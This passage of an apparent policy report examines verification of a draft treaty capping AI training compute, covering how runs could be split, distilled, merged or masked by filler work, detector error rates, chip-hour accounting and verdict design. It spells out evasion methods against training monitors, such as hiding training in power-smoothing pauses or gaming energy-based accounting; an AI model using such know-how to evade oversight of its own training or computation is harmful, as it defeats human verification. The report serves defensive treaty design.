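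With a 20 percent saving, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what otherwise takes 1.25×10^24 FLOP. A 76 percent saving would raise that to 4.2×10^24 FLOP, more than went into DeepSeek-V3.

Counting compute along a model's lineage would include the small model's compute, but enlargement can still lower the total. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the small model took 1 percent of the total compute, and the enlarged one still needed only about half the usual amount. Distillation and merging can conceal computation done elsewhere, whereas this saving comes from doing less computation, so there is no hidden compute to find.

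Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for enlarged models to half its normal level, or a fifth to be cautious. In the draft treaty that would mean 5×10^23 or 2×10^23 FLOP. The chips could apply this only if certificates recorded the size of the model at each stage. It would be simpler to treat enlargement like any other improvement in training methods and set one lower limit for everybody, though this would also restrict honest developers who don't enlarge their models.

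### Adding up the ancestors

For distillation and merging, the obvious remedy is to count the compute used to train every ancestor model. Casper and colleagues propose that developers count all the compute they expend upstream of the final system, including the training of any teacher. They say the Frontier Model Forum's method leaves a "distillation loophole", because a developer can train a student on a teacher's outputs and never report the teacher. As an example, they write that DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3 partly by distilling R1, but that the widely quoted budget of about 6 million dollars omits R1's training. The American agencies also call this budget misleading, but because it leaves out the cost of data distilled from American models. The two criticisms concern different teachers, and an assessment based on DeepSeek's own count would have missed both.

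One objection to counting the compute used to train a model's ancestors is that totals can only rise. A firm that makes hospital software might spend 2×10^23 FLOP on a new model each year, training it partly on answers from the previous year's model. In the fifth year the count would reach 10^24 FLOP and the treaty would stop the firm, although none of its models took more than a fifth of the limit. Ordinary web text adds to the problem because some of it came from models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. On a strict reading, every new model would start with a total over the limit from the treaty's first day.

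The objection to this growth is strong, but a patient state would use the same growth to evade the rule. Each generation could use almost the whole allowance and learn from the one before. After five generations the project would have used nearly 5×10^24 FLOP, and the experiments with simulated agents suggest that students can surpass their teachers. The main uncertainty is whether language models could keep improving this way or would level off after a generation or two.

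One compromise would count part of the teacher's compute toward the student's total, in proportion to how much of the teacher's output the student used. If the teacher took 10^24 FLOP to train and the student trained on 1 percent of its output, 10^22 FLOP would count toward the student's total. A state could shrink that share by having the teacher generate enormous amounts of unneeded text.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a fixed adjustment that does not accumulate. Whenever a developer uses distillation, the threshold would fall by the factor the technique saves, which they take to be ten. The draft treaty's threshold would fall to 10^23, which is already its limit for further training of old models. The hospital firm would exceed that limit and would have to make smaller models or stop training on its old models' answers. DeepSeek's student used 2.3×10^21 for fine-tuning, so it would be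 far below the limit unless the verifier also counted the computation used to train its starting weights.

A sensible rule might treat weights inherited from another model differently from text that model generated. Weights carry everything the earlier model learned, their records are short, and chips can be set to load only certified weights, so a verifier could count all the compute behind them. Text carries only a sample of what the earlier model learned, and nobody can trace its source after a few copies. For text, a treaty could probably do no better than add a fixed amount of compute for declared teachers and make a small allowance for text from the web. An undeclared teacher would still go undetected, at least until someone disclosed it or a provider complained.

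Open models are the other difficulty in counting the computation behind a model. At the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Casper and colleagues would leave free, openly available models and data out of the count, because their records are often inconsistent and because anyone can already use them as a starting point. The exemption would not cover anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and continue training it without counting the earlier computation.

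That exception is reasonable for companies, and the definition of a developer also covers several organisations working together under a formal agreement. But a government could have a friendly institute publish the base model without a written agreement, or wait seven months. The argument about the floor also works only for models already public when a treaty begins, because each later release raises the floor. With the register of old models described earlier, a treaty could exempt those models and require certificates for later ones.

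New York's original RAISE Act had a distillation clause close to another of Pistillo and Villalobos's proposals, that a student should fall under the rules whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold. The amended law dropped the clause, so a student trained with 10^24 operations on the answers of a teacher trained with 10^27 falls outside the definition. A company that made both models still has duties because of the teacher, but one that made only the student may have none.

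The original clause still required someone to show that distillation had taken place, which the arguments over Kimi K3 suggest is hard, and it didn't cover students of several teachers that were each below the threshold. It also wouldn't transfer well to a treaty that bans models instead of regulating them, because so many existing models have passed 10^24 FLOP that banning all their students would catch thousands of small, harmless models trained on their answers.

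## Which ordinary engineering practices look like evasion?

Developers use checkpoints, distillation and low-communication training to save money or time, or because long jobs would fail without them. They did not invent these techniques to get round a treaty. The table pairs nine common practices with the evasion that each resembles.

| Practice | Why developers do it | Evasion it resembles |
|---|---|---|
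| Restarting from a checkpoint | Hardware fails | Cutting one run into several jobs |
| Repeated fine-tuning | Products need updating | Keeping each update under a limit |
| Many small experiments | Testing ideas before a large run | Slicing up one project |
| Training in several data centres | Too little power at one site | Dispersing a run over exempt clusters |
| Sharing chips between serving and training | Chips would otherwise sit idle | Hiding training in inference |
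| Distilling a smaller model | Cheaper service for customers | Leaving out the teacher's compute |
| Merging models | Better results at no extra running cost | Leaving out the compute behind the parts |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Faster, and needs less memory | Lowering the count of operations |
| Filler work during training | Protecting the power grid | Masking the power pattern of training |

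Long training runs restart often. Developers save checkpoints at regular intervals to protect these runs against hardware and software failures, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. At the failure rate Meta had with Llama 3.1, a 47-day run on 1,000 H100s would stop about 23 times. Its records would contain about two dozen stretches of training, each starting from weights saved by an earlier one, and would look much like the records of a run that a state had split on purpose.

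Labs also run many small jobs, including experiments before a large run and frequent updates such as Cursor's. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it will sometimes be unclear whether a piece of basic research belongs to a particular model, because companies never keep their research completely separate.

A shortage of electricity pushes developers to split training across several sites. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre. In 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, which is hard to get at a single site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and reports that power has overtaken chips as the main limit on building AI.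 Seferis and Fist would flag any job that looks like training and exchanges data with the outside world, because training runs don't normally do so. This rule would probably have flagged the GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 runs.

Meta's cluster can do either training or inference. An operator who moves chips between the two as demand changes will have the same kind of mixed record as a state that dilutes its training with inference.

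Distillation and merging also have ordinary explanations. Developers distil their own models to make cheaper ones and merge fine-tuned versions to get a better one, though the evidence for merging comes from research papers, not from companies' accounts of their products. Low-precision arithmetic, such as the 8-bit format in which Meta's engineers measured their chips, is less of a problem. Switching formats doesn't lower the total under the draft treaty's counting rule, so a verifier doesn't need to ask why a developer switched.

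### Levelling the power draw

Training a large model usually involves thousands of chips that compute at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. A chip draws close to its maximum power while computing and close to its idle power while waiting. Across a large data centre, the resulting power swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

Choukse and colleagues found that the swings are concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, close to the natural frequencies of some turbine shafts and long transmission lines. Large enough swings at those frequencies could damage generators or destabilise the grid. In January 2019 an unstable power plant in Florida, with swings of about 200 megawatts, set off oscillations that stopped only when the operators took it out of service. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a customer's demand can rise or fall, and they can penalise customers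 whose use differs too much from what was planned, or reduce their supply.

One remedy is to keep the chips busy during the pauses with pointless calculations. Choukse and colleagues built a program that starts multiplying matrices whenever a chip's activity drops, and it slows training by less than 5 percent. Meta's version runs all the time and yields when the training needs the chip. It can draw nearly 800 watts on a chip rated at up to 1,200 and slows training by less than 3 percent. On a region-scale cluster, it removed the training pulses completely. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a third version, which sends each chip a stream of tiny test jobs and uses the response times to tell whether the chip is idle. Nvidia has also built power levelling into its hardware. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia details AI power supply adds Innoscience GaN* describes a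 "burner" mode that keeps the chip drawing power after a job ends abruptly, so that demand falls gradually.

To a verifier, filler work looks like masking. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that large-scale training, unlike inference, creates repeated power fluctuations across a whole facility. A power meter outside the building could therefore be a good way to spot training, but filler work removes these fluctuations. Filler work also uses the same arithmetic as training, so a FLOP counter on the chip would include it and overstate the size of an honest run. Oracle points out that standard monitoring tools make it hard to tell whether a chip is busy with training or with filler.

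Other ways of managing power could mislead an investigator. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks and dips in power use partly cancel out. Unrelated jobs would then start in a coordinated way, which an investigator might take as a sign that they are pieces of one project. Meta initially ran its chips at 960 watts instead of 1,200 so that the same power supply could support more of them, and total output rose by about 10 percent. Slowing chips down was one of the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tested on their training detector. They also tested adding up corrections over several batches before each update, which developers do to save memory, and updating a model while it serves users, much as Cursor does.

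### What could tell the two apart?

The draft treaty relies mainly on declarations made in advance, which Scher and colleagues require for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Later records must match the declaration, which makes it harder for a developer to invent an excuse afterwards. But the split run described earlier, with 445 jobs of 9×10^21 FLOP each, would need no declarations, and a state that declared the jobs anyway could truthfully describe each one as a short training job. Because honest developers change their plans halfway through, the draft has the treaty's technical body approve a set of small changes beforehand.

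A verifier could also ask for a business reason for splitting a run. A company that spreads a run over three sites can show that its electricity contract was too small to power the run at one. A ministry's explanation is harder to check, because it has no customers or profits to check it against and may say that the real reason is secret. It could also create a reason by never giving any one site enough power for a large cluster. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify every exemption they claim, using an itemised report that auditors can check, partly because companies may present ordinary capability work as safety work.

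An operator's habits are harder to fake than its stated reasons. If it has always run filler work on every cluster, doing so during one particular job is weak evidence of evasion. If its jobs shrank from 5×10^22 FLOP to 9×10^21 in the month the treaty took effect, that is stronger evidence, though honest developers may also shrink their jobs when a limit arrives to avoid paperwork. AI methods change so quickly that few habits last for years, and a government that expected to sign a treaty could form the habits it wanted during the negotiations.

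Tracking how weights are reused gives better evidence. A developer usually leaves the weights of a failed experiment unused, whereas an evader has to load the weights from each slice into the next job or merge them with others. Certificates attached to checkpoints would show whether weights were reused, so the verifier wouldn't have to guess motives. The test fails for distillation, because only text passes from one model to the next. It also fails if someone takes the weights to chips that don't issue certificates.

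Job sizes can also reveal evasion. Hardware failures interrupt a run at random points, so in the 47-day run the stretches between failures would average about 1.8×10^23 FLOP and vary widely, whereas the 445 slices would all be just under the reporting threshold. However, the operators of a shared cluster may limit every job to 24 hours, and 100 H100s perform about 8.6×10^21 FLOP in that time, also just under the threshold. An evader could also vary the sizes. If the state chose them at random between 10^21 and 9×10^21 FLOP, they would average 5×10^21, so it would need about 800 jobs instead of 445, with almost no extra overhead.

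Spending money for no engineering benefit looks suspicious in principle. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as a central one, so a government with a large data centre available would have to explain the extra expense. But this test misses the cheapest form of evasion, splitting a run into consecutive jobs, which costs almost nothing.

The cost test also wrongly flags filler work, which wastes energy by design to keep a site's power draw steady. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) puts its cost at tens of millions of dollars a year for a gigawatt-scale site. The operator can justify this by showing the utility's written limits, but that justification will weaken as alternatives appear. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes filters and energy storage on each rack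 that smooth the power without wasting energy or changing the training software, though the test covered only a 10-kilowatt prototype. Nvidia is adding energy storage to the power supplies of its GB300 racks, and says this can cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30 percent. Oracle says the smoothing features in some newer Nvidia racks wear out within one to two years, so filler work may stay in use for some time.

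### How many alarms would be right?

Because no single sign is decisive, a verifier might use an automatic detector to choose which jobs deserve a closer look. Rahman and Tajdari's detector recognised 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. The share of its alarms that are right also depends on how common hidden training is:

P = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

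Here P is the share of alarms that are right, r is the share of monitored jobs that are hidden training, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

Suppose the published rates apply to whole jobs and one job in 1,000 is hidden training. Among 100,000 jobs, the detector would flag about 99 of the 100 hidden training runs and about 3,057 of the other 99,900 jobs. Only about 3 in 100 flagged jobs would be hidden training.

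| Hidden training among monitored jobs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97 percent of the alarms were right, but more than half of the recordings were of training. Nobody knows what share of workloads would be training under a treaty. The detection rate would also be lower against a state that had studied the detector. At a detection rate of 43 percent, the lowest the retrained detector reached on a disguise it had not been trained on, between 1 and 2 alarms in 100 would be right.

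The detector outputs a probability, so a verifier can choose the threshold for raising an alarm. If one job in 1,000 is hidden training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, a thirtieth of the published figure, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be correct.

The calculation so far has treated each job as a single reading, but the published rates are for 30-second stretches of activity, and a day-long job has 2,880 of them. If one flagged stretch were enough for an alarm, about 98 percent of honest one-hour jobs would trigger one. If the verifier instead waited until the detector had flagged most of a job's stretches, random errors would almost never cause an alarm. In a five-minute job, which has ten stretches, the probability of six or more false flags is about one in six million, so nearly every alarm would be right.

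That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely. An inference service that mostly reads long documents can keep a chip as busy as training does, and a detector that mistakes it for training once will probably do so again on later readings. In the worst case, the entire 3.06 percent would come from honest jobs that the detector always gets wrong. Pooling the readings would then not help, and 3 alarms in 100 would still be right. If only one honest job in 1,000 always looked like training, about half of the alarms would be right, however long the verifier watched.

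The experiment can't show which case is closer to the truth. The recordings averaged only about five minutes, and neighbouring stretches overlapped by half. Just 537 were of something other than training, so the detector could have produced the whole false-positive rate by misjudging about 16 of them. The 537 included no multi-user inference, which is probably the honest work a verifier would see most.

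Evidence of a different kind would help more than more readings of the same signals. At the published rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of hidden training by about 32. If one job in 1,000 is hidden training, a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about half, and a third to 97 percent. Rahman recommends whistleblowers and forensic accounting, which might reveal chips, power or staff that went to an undeclared project. Nobody has measured how often those sources are wrong.

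Even unreliable alarms can help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose a country runs 10,000 monitored jobs a year and ten are hidden training. If the published rates apply per job, the detector would raise about 316 alarms. The United States and Russia carried out 18 nuclear inspections a year. If inspectors visited the same number of flagged jobs, chosen at random, they would have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one hidden run, compared with less than 2 percent if they chose from all 10,000 jobs.

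### When the accused is a government

Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms on the assumption that each one costs little. For a cloud customer, that is reasonable.

A wrongly flagged government has to admit a rival's inspectors to a sensitive site or face a public charge of cheating. Under the draft treaty, unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The coalition could respond with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the project. A government that had kept to the treaty might decide that compliance wasn't protecting it, and the accuser might resume its own training because it believed the other side already had. Even a true explanation may take years to settle the matter, as it did with the Soviet silos.

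False alarms also help real evaders. After 300 of them, officials will doubt the next alarm, and a guilty government can cite the earlier false alarms in its defense.

A state could also use a normal practice as cover. Choukse and colleagues considered filling the pauses in training with a useful low-priority job instead of pointless arithmetic. They preferred the arithmetic because the chip would have to save and restore a useful job at every pause, which causes delays. A state that could tolerate the delays might run a second, hidden training job in the pauses and declare it as filler. It could also order every data centre in the country to level its power draw, ostensibly to protect the grid. A flat power trace would then be no reason to suspect any particular site.

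### Safe harbours for declared practices

The draft treaty has several safe harbours, which are provisions that protect people from an accusation if they meet listed conditions. Developers may use techniques on the approved list and make small changes the technical body has approved beforehand. The technical body can also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, some of which could exceed the 10^24 limit under supervision. These safe harbours cover what a model is for and how developers train it. A treaty would also need safe harbours for how operators run data centres.

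The conditions should be easy for an honest operator to meet and hard for an evader. Meta's filler program, for example, works only on data in the chip's registers, the tiny stores next to its arithmetic units, and never uses main memory. Training a large model requires main memory because the weights are stored there. A treaty could permit such filler if the operator used a published program and agreed to spot checks. During a check, the operator would pause the main job and run the filler alone. The chip should then draw a lot of power while its memory traffic stays near zero. Baker and colleagues want the verifier to rule out undeclared large-scale uses of declared clusters, so the operator would also need to list filler separately in its compute accounts.

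Other practices would need different conditions. A developer could restart a run as often as necessary if a certificate carried the FLOP count forward each time. A company short of power could train at several sites if it declared them beforehand as one cluster and counted their compute together. Small experiments could share a yearly allowance if any later job that loaded their weights also counted their compute toward its own total.

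Declared practices would also give the detector better data. Scher and Thiergart hope to get labelled examples from temporary access to code, and these might remove many of the consistent errors that pooling can't. Inspectors would have to choose the examples themselves, since a state could otherwise offer only harmless ones or label hidden training as something else.

Any safe harbour also shows evaders what to imitate, so it should protect operators from being presumed guilty but not from random checks, and the parties would need to revise its conditions as methods change. The draft's broadest safe harbour covers all runs below 10^22 FLOP without further conditions, and each of the 445 slices would qualify if inspectors counted it as a separate run.

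## How can a verdict be computed so that restructuring gains little?

If a verdict covered a model's whole lineage, the second of the 445 slices would bring the total to 1.8×10^22 FLOP and trigger a report. The 112th slice would put the total over the limit, with three quarters of the training still to do.

Adding up compute along the lineage settles where a run begins, but not what counts as training, which chips the rule covers or how the limit should change as methods improve. Those questions need other design choices, each of which has drawbacks.

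| Design choice | Privacy | Performance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up compute along the lineage | Sealed logs link each model to its ancestors | Very small | Inspectors could do it for declared runs; automation needs certificates |
| Account for all covered chips' time | Shows how busy a data centre is | Some reruns of declared work | Very hard for large fleets under low limits |
| Presume training unless shown otherwise | Operators keep records of customers' requests | Unusual work waits for clearance | Small experiments only |
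| Review well below the limit | Inspectors see more lawful projects | Delays | Possible now |
| Allow the answer "needs review" | Slightly more output | Delays | Possible now |
| Inspect a random sample closely | A few jobs lose most of their secrecy | About the size of the sample | Needs computers both sides trust |
| Let the rule's software change | Little | Chips may stop if an update lapses | Needs agreed approvers |

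### Explaining every chip-hour

A lineage total is of little use if the same chips also trained something undeclared, so the verifier needs to account for all the computation those chips could have done.

Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents and the verifier examines 90 days of the chips' work. At full speed, the chips can perform about 7.7×10^26 FLOP in that time, so the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is 0.13 percent of the total. The whole fleet could reach the limit in 2.8 hours, or 130 of its chips could reach it over the 90 days. To rule out one forbidden run, the verifier has to account for about 99.87 percent of the fleet's capacity.

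Chips run below their peak speed on real workloads. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and that about 50 percent is common in training. At 50 percent, the fleet performs 3.8×10^26 FLOP and the limit rises to 0.26 percent of that total.

This is harder than it looks because the verifier has to know the chips' utilisation. If it compared the declared work with their peak capacity, half the capacity would be unexplained, enough for 385 forbidden runs. If it instead assumed 50 percent utilisation and the operator's engineers quietly reached 51, the declared work would finish early and free 2 percent of the chips' time, enough for seven forbidden runs. To keep the error below one run, the verifier would need to know the utilisation to within about an eighth of a percentage point. Meta's training speed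 for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

Errors in the other direction hurt honest operators. An honest operator that reached only 45 percent when the verifier expected 50 could not account for a tenth of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators run their chips more efficiently, which would mean giving technical assistance to a rival.

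The demand eases with a smaller fleet or a higher limit:

| Fleet (H100-equivalents) | Limit (FLOP) | Limit as a share of 90 days' work, at full utilisation | At 50 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^24 | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| 10,000 | 10^24 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 10^24 | 13% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 10^25 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 13% | 26% |

Shortening the period doesn't help. The limit is 12 percent of what the large fleet can do in a day, but a state can spread a hidden run over many days.

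Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. The verifier can convert the declared operations into chip-hours, which requires the utilisation figure. It can estimate total operations from the power the chips draw. Or it can check that each chip-hour has the power pattern expected of an already verified job, although an operator might run a job in fewer hours while keeping the same pattern.

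*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests of the second method on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy used per operation varied 25-fold, mostly with the number format and partly with the values being multiplied. An operator can therefore run the declared work on values that take little energy to multiply, claim it used values that take more, and use the saved energy for hidden work. In one test, the hidden work reached 41 percent of the machine's capacity without the total energy exceeding what an honest run might use. The paper's worst-case bound is 116 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

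Extra checks lower the bound to 5.9 percent, but the verifier has to rerun the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and assume that the hidden work resembles the 8-bit language-model calculations that Kimpson and colleagues measured. They say no method of observing the clock is ready for use, and they haven't extended the bound from one chip to a whole data centre. If it carried over unchanged, 5.9 percent of the large fleet's capacity would be 4.5×10^25 FLOP, or 45 times the draft's limit. The bound would be tight enough to enforce the draft's limit on a fleet of about 2,200 chips, or a limit of 10^26 FLOP on the large fleet.

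Baker and colleagues designed their framework for thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s perform 1.5×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so the draft requires far finer accounting than they intended to provide.

Dividing the fleet works better than measuring it more precisely. Suppose network taps like those Cankaya proposes separate the chips into groups of 250, so that no group can help train another's model. Each group can perform 1.9×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and 5.9 percent of that is about 1.1×10^23, a ninth of the 10^24 limit. A lawful run just under the limit still fits in one group and takes about 47 days. The division would hinder work that needs more than 250 closely connected chips, such as serving very large models to many users.

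A treaty could avoid this accounting by capping the number of chips each state owns, since the verifier would not need to know what the chips were doing. But 32 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a cap low enough to prevent that would require closing almost every AI data centre.

### Presuming that work is training

Some chip time will remain unexplained, and the rule must specify how to treat it. Under the draft, chips are switched off if inspectors can't verify their use. A verdict could apply the same presumption by counting all computation as training until the operator shows otherwise, so operators would gain nothing by mislabelling training.

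The presumption also lets a detector learn only what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, without having to anticipate new ways of disguising training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted such a model to inference and idling. The data were 23.4 hours of recordings from a sensor measuring the current flowing into the chip. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training hidden by five kinds of disguise. When the operator alternated training with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

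The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in the 100,000-chip fleet had that rate, the verifier would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier would have to supervise the recordings, and probably repeat them when the operator changed its software.

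Honest operators would have to prove more. For inference, they would keep customers' requests so that the verifier could rerun a sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model. But the requests may contain medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to store their requests. Small customers could be exempt, provided the verifier checked that they weren't one large customer under many names.

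Scientific simulations and other non-AI work are harder to rerun with little compute. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors, or letting the verifier inspect the code where it isn't sensitive. The rules could include safe harbours for filler work and other routine practices.

The presumption can be useful without catching every disguise, because disguises can require extra compute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a monitor that follows the rhythm of training in a whole facility's power use. In simulations, only one of eight disguises defeated it, by making the amount of work in each training step vary wildly. Over a full day, the monitor still caught at least 87 percent of those runs, with false alarms on 0.1 percent of runs. In small-scale training, the disguise took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach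 the same result. Hiding a 10^24 FLOP run this way would therefore take 1.9×10^24 to 3.7×10^24 FLOP, and the verifier would have to find 0.25 to 0.48 percent of the large fleet's capacity instead of 0.13 percent.

### A third answer

A strict presumption would fail almost every large operator, because a fleet of 100,000 chips can't explain its time to within 0.13 percent. But calling the operator compliant would ignore the gap. A third answer, "needs review", avoids both errors. Let L be the limit, D the largest lineage total in the declared work and X the compute that nobody can explain:

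- If D is above L, the answer is "over the limit".
- If D + X is at or below L, the answer is "compliant".
- Otherwise, the answer is "needs review".

Adding X to D assumes the worst case, in which all the unexplained compute went into the largest declared model. X also has to carry over from one period to the next, or a state could hide a little compute each quarter. In the 250-chip groups, X could reach 4.5×10^23 FLOP in a year, so a model with a declared total above 5.5×10^23 FLOP would need review.

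The draft's exempt hardware is another reason to start reviews well below the limit. One exempt cluster can contribute about 5×10^23 FLOP in a year, and MIRI's later limit on cluster memory doesn't change that figure. Baker and colleagues note that small violations in different categories can add up to a large one, and suggest setting each category's threshold at, for example, half the overall limit. Halving the draft's limit would leave room for the exempt cluster but not for X as well.

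The response to a "needs review" verdict matters as much as the arithmetic, since a government that expects a public accusation will fight every review. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses. The verifier first asks for clarification, then concentrates its checks on the doubtful site. If that fails, it can ask for more detailed output or have people examine the records, starting with the operator's own staff. In an emergency it can demand a pause. The parties could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state can't build a forbidden model through many activities that each raise only a small doubt. These penalties would sometimes fall on an innocent state.

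### What else should the verifier see?

A yes-or-no verdict can't tell apart the two states with ten jobs each below 10^22 FLOP, one training unrelated models and the other ten slices of one model. Suppose that two of the first state's jobs happen to be large. A few extra numbers would distinguish the states:

| What the verifier receives | Unrelated models | Slices of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Is every job below 10^22 FLOP? | Yes | Yes |
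| Jobs between 5×10^21 and 10^22 | 2 | 10 |
| Jobs that loaded another job's weights | 0 | 9 |
| Largest lineage total, to the nearest power-of-ten band | 10^21 to 10^22 | 10^22 to 10^23 |

The last line is probably the most useful for how little it reveals. It shows only the rough scale of the state's largest project, and spreading the work over more jobs doesn't change it. Counting jobs near the threshold works less well for big fleets. The 445 slices add up to 4×10^24 FLOP, about half a percent of what 100,000 chips can do in 90 days, and could go unnoticed among ordinary experiments. The count is still useful because it can expose slices linked only by text, as in distillation, which a lineage total would miss.

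Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes could leak algorithms or small amounts of data, though copying a large model would take terabytes. The numbers in the table fit in a few bytes, but yes-or-no verdicts on 10,000 jobs a year, at one bit each, add up to 1.25 kilobytes. Issuing one verdict per data centre each quarter would be safer than issuing one per job.

Size in bytes measures how much information someone could smuggle out through a dishonest test, but even a very small fact can be valuable. For example, a government may not want a rival to know that its largest project has just grown tenfold. Reporting the band only when it reaches 10^23 would protect most projects but would miss the ten slices.

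### Should the test be public?

An evader who can read a published test knows exactly what to satisfy. Rahman and Tajdari's detector did far worse against an evader who could study it. Baker and colleagues also note that open tests are easier to cheat, and suggest that a rival might accept a secret test if agreed software restricted what the test could read and released only "pass" or "fail".

But the verifier could use a secret test for private purposes. For instance, the test could return "needs review" whenever a chip ran a certain kind of military model, and the state could not tell this from an honest suspicion.

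Publishing how a pattern detector works helps evaders because they can practise against it. Publishing how a lineage total works helps them much less, since knowing that the chips add up all earlier compute doesn't make the sum any smaller. This is a good reason to base verdicts on accounting and use pattern detectors only to choose where to look.

The parties could also publish the procedure and keep the random choices secret until the work is done. The verifier might inspect one randomly chosen moment of computation for every 3.3×10^23 FLOP performed. The chance of landing on a hidden run at least once is

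P = 1 − e^(−C/s)

where C is the run's compute and s is the compute per inspection. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, P is 95 percent. It stays the same whether the run is one job or 445, because the chance depends on the compute and not on the number of jobs. Inspectors who landed on one slice would see that it loaded another job's weights and could follow the chain.

The 100,000-chip fleet would need about 2,300 such inspections every 90 days. The same assurance would take 23 inspections under a limit of 10^26. Both sides could contribute to the random number after the operator had committed to its records, so that neither could steer the choice.

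### Changing the rule after signature

Any test will need revision as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit would have to fall by about a quarter every three months. If the compute needed falls by a third a year, roughly what Rahman assumes under a treaty, the limit would have to fall by about 10 percent a quarter. But each cut makes the fleet harder to account for, because the limit becomes a smaller share of its capacity. After a year at the faster rate, the large fleet's limit would fall from 0.13 percent of its capacity to 0.04 percent.

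Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless their firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) is updated regularly, for example every three months. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough named parties have signed it, and different kinds of change can need different signatures. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring unanimous approval by designated parties, which guards against abuse, or a supermajority.

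Requiring unanimity to update the rules would repeat the problem of the SS-19, so what happens when the parties disagree matters a great deal. If the old rule simply continues, delay favours the evader. If the rule expires and the chips fall back to a stricter one, such as a small maximum cluster size, a state with a loophole has a reason to negotiate. But a state with few chips could then shut down a rival's data centres by refusing routine updates. Aarne and Petrie include a baseline set of rules that serves as both the fallback and a bill of rights, which might guarantee, for instance, that hospitals and existing AI services could keep running.

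Scher and colleagues call many of the draft's numbers guesses that need more study. They suggest keeping such details outside the main agreement, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does by having each country settle the details of its inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. With the details kept separate, a technical body could revise a test without reopening the main agreement.

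### Trying to beat the rule before anyone signs it

Baker and colleagues call for verification proposals to be red-teamed by companies, by intelligence agencies or in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. Most security testers try to break the device, but teams in a contest about restructuring would leave it alone and try to get the forbidden result while obeying the rule.

Such a contest could be cheap if the organisers scaled everything down a thousandfold:

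1. They set a limit of 10^21 FLOP and publish the rule's software.
2. Each team gets 10^22 FLOP and has to train the best model it can, with every job passing the software's test.
3. The organisers openly train reference models with 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the limit.
4. Judges compare each team's model with the reference models on tasks that the teams haven't seen.

A team whose model matched the fivefold reference would have an evasion factor of five. Negotiators could then change the rule or set the real limit five times lower. The contest would also test the guess by Petrie and colleagues that combining permitted models is unlikely to help more than a tenfold increase in compute would. At two dollars an hour for an H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, a team's compute would cost less than $6,000 at full utilisation, or less than $12,000 at 50 percent.

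The results might not carry over to models a thousand times larger. Merging and distillation in particular may work better or worse at scale, so the organisers would need a few larger trials. An intelligence service that found a good evasion might keep it secret for later use, so prizes would attract university and company teams more reliably than governments.

One round of the contest wouldn't be enough, because in Rahman and Tajdari's tests new disguises kept getting past a detector that had already learned the old ones. The organisers could repeat the contest until several rounds produced no better evasion, and run it again whenever the software changed. They could also test the hardware at the same time by giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

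### Can rivals build hardware they both trust in time?

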